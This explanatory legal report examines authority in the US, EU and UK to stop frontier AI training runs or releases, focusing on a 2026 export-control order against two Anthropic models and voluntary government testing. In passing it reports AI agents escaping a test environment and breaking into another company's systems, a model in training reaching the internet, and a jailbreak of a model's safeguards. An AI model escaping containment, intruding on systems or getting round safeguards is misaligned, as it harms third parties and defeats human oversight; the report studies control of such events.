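# Legal authority to block a frontier AI training run or release in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

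## What it means to stop a frontier model, and who could do it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build each model through one or more training runs, which are very large computations that produce or further develop the model before anyone outside the company uses it. Whether a public authority could halt that process was a fairly theoretical question until the summer of 2026. In June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on other computer systems over many steps) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

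As of December 2026, some authorities can take a released model off a market, but the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no law written to let an authority forbid a training run. An authority might try to use an older statute to forbid one, but no government is publicly known to have done so. Much of the apparent government veto over new models, particularly in the United States, rests on requests that companies chose to follow.

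### Training, internal use, release, withdrawal

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company document from November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A legal analysis also needs to distinguish blocking a model's release from withdrawing it after release, because the two may require different powers.

A stop during training means that the developer halts the computation or never starts it. Only a stop at this stage can keep a capability from existing at all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company took both steps in the summer of 2026. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

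Internal use begins when the company's own staff, or its automated research systems, start using the model. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved a geometric conjecture of Paul Erdős. The model had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Such stops can be partial. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company paused only those internal activities with Astra, a model then in development, that fell short of stricter security requirements. A rule that applies only to selling or publishing a model does not cover internal use, and a developer can do a great deal with a model it never sells, including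 research towards the next one.

Release means making the model available outside the developer, whether to selected partners or to everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Withdrawal comes after release, as with the two Anthropic models of June 2026, which customers were already using when the company switched them off. Withdrawal is less complete when a model drives agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how to halt running AI systems, lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips underneath and the power supply. The developer typically controls the model and the servers that run it, while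 other firms control most of the rest. If the developer shuts down its part, instructions already issued may still go through, and the shutdown does not undo messages already sent or payments already made.

Of the examples for these four stages, only the withdrawal began with a government. In the other three, the company stopped itself, which leaves open what a government could have done if the company had wanted to continue.

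### What counts as a power

The most demanding arrangement is pre-approval, also called licensing or preclearance, under which a developer may not act until an authority approves. New medicines reach the market this way. The burden is on the developer, who may not proceed if the authority does not respond. Current US policy on frontier models disclaims pre-approval. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for early government access, and Perez cites its proviso that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models.

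A developer may proceed until an authority issues a stop order telling it to cease, restrict or withdraw something, after which continuing is unlawful. This shifts the burden from the developer to the authority, which must first notice the problem and then find a legal basis for acting. The June order against Anthropic was of this type. It targeted access by foreign nationals, but the company shut down access for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality.

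Some authorities can make a demand and fine a company that ignores it. The European Commission has this kind of power over general-purpose models under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. Formally, this differs little from a stop order, but its effect depends a good deal on the size of the fine, since a developer with enough at stake might pay a modest fine and carry on.

Courts can also stop a training run or release by injunction, which is a judge's order to do or stop doing something. A claimant or an agency must bring the case, and it must be based on a legal wrong. Courts have already intervened against automated systems. In 2020 an Italian court held that the food-delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders with a discriminatory algorithm and had to change it. Among 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez examined, courts stopped the system in 41, more often on public-law grounds (28) than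 in private disputes (13). None of this required a statute about AI, so a survey of AI law can easily overlook courts.

A government can also ask a developer to delay a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in late June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI complied under protest, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. The request became public two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI's executives presumably considered what might follow a refusal. This put real pressure on OpenAI, but the request alone had no legal force, and no court could have enforced it if OpenAI had released the model on its original schedule.

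Duties to report or publish can be mistaken for powers to stop a model because they are binding and carry penalties. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. New York's RAISE Act, whose current text takes effect in January 2027, contains a similar duty. A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty. But as Perez notes, neither statute lets anyone interrupt the model during or after such an incident. A developer that files its report on time has met the reporting duty, even if the model is still running. The report may give another authority the evidence it needs to act, if that authority has its own power to do so.

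The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Congress has not passed it, so nobody can use it.

### The pauses of 2026

The publicly known halts of frontier training were the developers' own decisions. OpenAI stopped one run after a model in training reached the open internet on 20 September 2026, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October. Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February, and in April it froze changes to its training environments (the sets of tasks its models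 practise on) for about a month. It disclosed both only at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The April freeze did not halt all training. Up to six months passed before disclosure, which shows how little an outside authority might know about events at this stage. The US government was not pressing for a stop either. In the week of OpenAI's September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

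OpenAI and Anthropic have rules about halting or delaying development in their own policies. OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits in its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of the three competitive situations the policy describes. Each company decides whether the conditions in its policy have been met, and each can revise its policy. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework.

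### Seven of forty

Perez has made the most systematic attempt to find out how far AI law provides for stopping anything. He collected forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services: statutes and regulations from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, a few international texts, technical standards, and AI companies' safety frameworks. He left out laws that regulate older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law, and laws that only prohibit a kind of output, such as deepfakes. He does not claim the list is exhaustive.

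An instrument counted if a binding provision gave a public authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a system to be built with the ability to halt. Suspending a single user's account did not count. Seven of the forty instruments met this test.

The fraction depends a good deal on which forty instruments were counted. Thirteen are US state statutes on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address one problem, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate frameworks. Seven of the fifteen national and regional instruments that remain contain a binding stop requirement. Five of the seven are Asian: two Chinese, two South Korean and one Vietnamese. The only American one is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer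 has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, while other customers can keep using the system. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

That leaves the EU AI Act, which has two relevant provisions. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in certain sensitive fields, the Act requires a stop button or something similar, but only the people overseeing the system may press it, not a public authority. For the general-purpose models underneath such systems, Perez finds only one binding provision in all forty instruments, Article 93(1)(c) of the Act, which lets the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. He classes it as a power over market availability only, and on that reading it does not cover a training run or a model that stays inside the company.

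The count leaves out general law, which is a serious limit here. Export control regulates an activity much older than AI, so it falls outside the forty, yet it was the basis for the only government order in 2026 that took frontier models away from their users. Emergency powers, data protection, consumer law and the ordinary jurisdiction of courts are missing for similar reasons. Perez's survey therefore supports the claim that legislators have written very little AI-specific law for stopping a frontier model, but not the stronger claim that governments have no means of stopping one.

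The technical means to stop a system may be missing as well as the legal authority. In 972 of Perez's 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the harmful system. He judged that in 632 of those a stop was possible in principle but some necessary element was absent. That element was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. The 506 cases are weaker evidence for new powers than they appear, because most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes, defamation and biased classifiers, and a coding rule counted harms from such fabricated content as cases of missing authority. Among the 35 cases with agentic systems, authority was missing in five and technical means in thirty. Those thirty are also a poor guide to frontier models, since they are mainly vehicles and robots and include only six software agents. They do suggest that a valid order will achieve little if the recipient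 has no reliable way to carry it out.

### What to ask of each power

The first question about any power over a frontier model is who holds it, because agencies that share a power may each wait for another to act. The second is what must happen before the power can be used, and whether the authority or the company decides that it has happened. The stage at which the power applies matters as much, because a power over sales does not cover training or internal use.

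It is easy to overlook how quickly an authority can act. OpenAI expects its own staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of an alert. The AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems range from two to fifteen days, and an authority might begin to act only after it receives the report. The penalty then determines whether a company that disagrees will comply or accept the penalty instead.

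Finally, a developer needs to know whether it can challenge the order before complying or only afterwards, who would review it, and who decides when the model may run again. Perez found the existing provisions especially weak on the last point, since none of the seven binding instruments fully explains when operation may resume.

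## The US export-control order against two Anthropic models, June 2026

Export control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to share them with foreign nationals at home. The US Commerce Department had applied this law to AI mainly by restricting chip exports, above all to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Its order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was the first known use of the law to restrict access to a particular frontier model.

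### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

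Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards, for Fable 5, and the government learned of their report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the 90-minute limit as part of the Commerce Department's order, which would make it a legal deadline. In Axios' chronology, it was only a demand, and Anthropic kept the models running after the 90 minutes had passed.

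The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces its main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut everyone out of Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. that day.

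The controls lasted 18 days and were lifted in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it was the more heavily guarded version of the same model. On 30 June a third letter withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

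The withdrawal was conditional. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based it on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The last commitment extended to models Anthropic had not yet released, although the order concerned only two existing models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

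### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly turned to export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

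Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order. It said the technique had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said it had then tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

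Anthropic and the government agree that a jailbreak existed but disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for an outsider to repeat, which makes it more credible, but the company ran the tests itself and had left the exploit code out of its first statement. The government has published no technical findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, was asked in July whether BIS had done its own analysis. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an order based on the safeguards being weak.

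Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It is unclear whether the classifier led officials to withdraw the controls. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances did (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### From the statute to the letter

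The Commerce Department did not have to win this argument before acting. Tracing the law from the statute down to the letter shows why.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the President may restrict exports, re-exports (onward shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The Act applies to goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, which it calls "items". Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the President delegated this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations.

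"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the blueprints for an engine. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter never identified the items for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was the necessary information.

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. An export order could therefore apply to foreign engineers working in California.

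Most licence requirements come from a public list of controlled items, which BIS amends by publishing rules. BIS can also act outside the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement binds the company immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, including sales by Nvidia. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said that the June order had no interagency review.

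Early commentators had to guess at the directive's legal basis. Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June, thought an "is informed" letter likely, as did Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Perez was therefore wrong in October to describe the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated.

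Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

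Neither provision clearly covers the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including those with no link to military intelligence, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. On the second provision, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the next paragraph of the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's testimony a month later suggests that it had not followed the interagency part of that process.

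### Weights, outputs or any use

The larger difficulty is identifying what Anthropic was allegedly exporting. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein set out three possibilities: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Weights are the most natural thing to call technology, but controlling them would have very little effect on customers. When someone uses a model online, the server runs the model and sends back only the answer, so the user never receives the weights or the source code. A control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees who handle them directly, whose access probably counts as a release, according to the Harvard Law Review.

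In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added certain model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091. The entry was therefore still formally on the list in June 2026, but Lutnick did not rely on it. BIS still has power over weights without the entry. Section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations, so an "is informed" letter does not seem to need a list entry.

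The argument about outputs is that a model's answer might itself meet the definition of technology if a person needs it to build a controlled cyberattack tool. Sending that answer to a foreign user would plainly release it, which avoids the problem that the weights stay on the server. But Lutnick's order named the models and no category of output. It would also be odd to ban every answer, including help with a cover letter, because a few might be dangerous. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. That defense would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

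Only a control on any use of the models explains what happened to customers, but it is the hardest of the three to reconcile with BIS's past positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release.

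The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Commerce might answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. On this view, access might amount to a slow release of the model. The essay replies with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. This is a good reply for foreign users inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For them, a simpler and stronger argument is that the model was never sent anywhere.

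The essay also mentions an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely, which might have covered Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily have relied on both this exception and the argument that online use does not release a model, because under that argument it had not disseminated Fable 5 in the relevant sense, however many people were using it.

The main sentence of Lutnick's letter required a licence for the "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models and did not mention online use. Under BIS's published opinions, Anthropic could at least have argued that serving customers online was none of the three. The company instead read the order as a direction to suspend "all access" by foreign nationals, and Mayer Brown reads it similarly. The calls before the letter can have left little doubt about what the government wanted.

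### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months earlier, the House of Representatives had assumed that BIS lacked this power when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may control under the 2018 Act. The bill passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

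The bill's supporters wanted to stop Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips from renting time on them in data centres elsewhere. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, agreed that the law did not explicitly cover remote access.

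This counts against the Commerce Department but is not decisive. House members' beliefs in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and a court would look first at the words of the Act. The advisory opinions are probably better evidence against the order, since they record how the agency understood those words for years.

The bill was still pending in the Senate at the end of July, when Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Its effect on AI models would depend on which version became law. The House text covers a foreign person's access, over any network, to any item under US jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That is broad enough to support an order like the one against Anthropic. The narrower Senate version, as Sen.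 McCormick's office (2025) described it, covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China who use items on the control list through rented servers, processors and storage. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for chips. Because BIS has now taken model weights off the list, the Senate version might not apply to a frontier model.

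### What the power could do to a training run

BIS has not publicly tried to stop a training run with an export order, so its reach at that stage must be inferred from the rules. The most direct effect would be on staff. Employees share source code, weights and technical know-how throughout a run, and releasing them to a foreign colleague can be a deemed export, whether or not using a model online is also an export, which is doubtful. BIS could therefore send a developer a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person works on the next model, if it could show the risk required by section 744.22(b).

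For two weeks, the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing either of the two finished models without a licence. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, and that over a longer period it would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. The damage a similar order would do to a training run would depend on how many of the people running it lacked US citizenship or permanent residence. The company could continue the run with everyone else once it had separated their work from that of their foreign colleagues.

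Location also matters, because a US company that wanted to train in a foreign data centre would have to send chips, code or weights abroad, all of which are exports in the ordinary sense. BIS already uses controls on such exports against foreign developers. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier run needs. The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. BIS says the rule is meant to hinder those companies from training advanced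 models, so it is the closest US export control comes to regulating training itself.

These export controls would not stop an American company from training a model in Texas with American staff, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. The rules on "in-country transfer" would not apply either, because the regulations define it as a change of user or use inside a foreign country. Nor would the controls stop the same staff from using the model internally.

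Strictly, the order did not cover most of what Anthropic's American customers were doing in June. They lost access because the company could not tell them apart from foreign users. That may change, as HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check nationality could comply with the next order by cutting off only foreign users, which would make export control a much weaker way to take a model off the American market. Business customers would still need to check how their own staff use the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company whose internal tools pass a foreign employee's prompts to a controlled model may have a deemed-export problem.

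### Challenging an order

A developer that ignored an order would risk criminal prosecution. Wilful violations of the 2018 Act carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export. The developer's practical choices are to apply for a licence, negotiate or sue.

Anthropic negotiated with the government. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Officials told the company that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns. Neither section 744.22(b) nor the June letter specified what would count as addressing them, and the four House members asked Lutnick for these criteria and who would decide. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks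 earlier, which must have made a long court case less attractive.

A lawsuit would have been difficult in any case. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that skipped a required procedure. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control functions from the APA's rules on public rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, such as a free-speech claim, or argue that the agency acted entirely outside its legal authority. The second kind of claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected one from a Chinese textile company on BIS's export blacklist because the company had not shown that BIS violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Cremean (2026), a law review article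 on the 2018 Act, also expects courts to uphold export-related decisions.

The narrower test weakens the arguments about remote access, because the government benefits if it is unclear whether using a model online is an export. Under ordinary review, a court could decide that question itself. A claim that the department skipped a procedure the statute expressly requires, such as the notice process that the House members raised, looks more promising, because a court can more easily call a mandatory step a clear limit.

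The only known lawsuit was filed in federal court in Washington on 23 June by a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports Legion's claim that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion also argues that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

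Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts generally will not rule on an order that is no longer in force, though Legion could reply that Commerce has expressly kept the option of reimposing it. No ruling in the case is publicly known. If courts cannot act within a few weeks, the government may be able to issue a legally doubtful order, get what it wants and withdraw the order before a judge rules on it.

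### Use since June

BIS is not publicly known to have sent such an order about any other model. This is weaker evidence that no others exist than it would be for most powers, because "is informed" letters are private. The public learned of this one when Anthropic announced it. An order that took a widely used model offline would be hard to hide, but a letter that only delayed a release, or kept foreign staff away from an unreleased model, might never become public.

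Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. If so, the order is hard to explain by capability alone, though the government would say the difference was how Anthropic responded to the jailbreak.

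Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for emerging technologies, so that every developer would know which capabilities worried the government. The November rule created no such control for models, and it removed the only entry that had covered them. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases. In the meantime, he pointed developers to the voluntary review process in the June executive order, and added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

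## Voluntary testing agreements and White House requests

When Kessler recommended voluntary review to developers in July 2026, the Commerce Department had already been testing frontier models by agreement since 2024. An executive order in June 2026 added a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Neither the agreements nor the order lets an official forbid a release. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers for about two weeks that summer because the White House had asked it to.

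### What the testing agreements provide

The US AI Safety Institute signed the first two agreements on 29 August 2024, as memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would also work with the companies on testing methods and planned to suggest safety improvements.

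The agreements continued after President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which they and the institute began. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes the continuing arrangement as voluntary and gives an example. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, and kept testing it after release. Its staff reported two new security flaws to OpenAI, which decided how to respond and fixed them within one business day.

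On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary testing agreements. A spokesperson confirmed that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

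Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a power to delay or forbid a release, or a penalty for a company that stops cooperating. The 2026 announcement describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements". A company could grant the government a veto by contract, but there is no public sign that any of the five did. NIST is not a regulator, so it has no power of its own to act if a developer ignores its findings. The access NIST describes is also tied to release, so a developer could train a model and use it internally for months before CAISI saw it.

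In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the president had clear authority to make vetting compulsory and proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that a model would expose critical infrastructure to attack, it could warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence. CISA's director could then draw on a federal response fund to help public bodies and companies find weaknesses and protect their networks, but only if the director judged that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. The developer could still release the model on schedule.

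### Executive Order 14409

In early May, the administration was reportedly considering pre-clearance of new models. Disagreement over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be then delayed the executive order for weeks. The order Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the programme voluntary.

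Section 3 deals with frontier models. Section 3(a) requires a group of agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" (roughly, their ability to hack) and a threshold above which a model should be designated a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the "determination" in consultation with CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. It is not entirely clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it.

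Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, assumes that the director does both. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his objection that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", and that a developer can decline only the later step of handing over access. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored. Koopman is right that the order gives developers no way to refuse an assessment, but the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation to run the benchmark on an unreleased model.

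Designation imposes no duty under the order. It makes a model eligible for the voluntary framework in section 3(b), which the agencies were to design with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. That release may come well before the model reaches the general public. Section 3 does not provide for bad test results.

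Section 3(c) of the order provides that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. This applies to the development of new models as well as their release, so officials cannot use section 3 to require approval for a training run. Section 3(c) does not prohibit licensing under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require an export licence for Anthropic's two models, and nothing in the order prevented it.

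Under section 5, no one can enforce the order against the government in court, either. If an agency began to demand approval before release, a developer could not sue under section 3(c) and would have to show that the agency had no statutory power to make the demand. The president can amend or revoke the proviso at any time.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

GPT-5.6 was the first hard case for the voluntary approach, and it arose before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

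The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, two White House offices that advise the president and coordinate policy but do not license products. On 24 June Altman also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it now handled models of that calibre this way.

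On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ slightly on the government's part in choosing them. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI just sent officials a list. Axios reported that the government had approved the participants. Altman had told his staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. It is more likely that the government approved the participants than that it was only told about them, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own employees.

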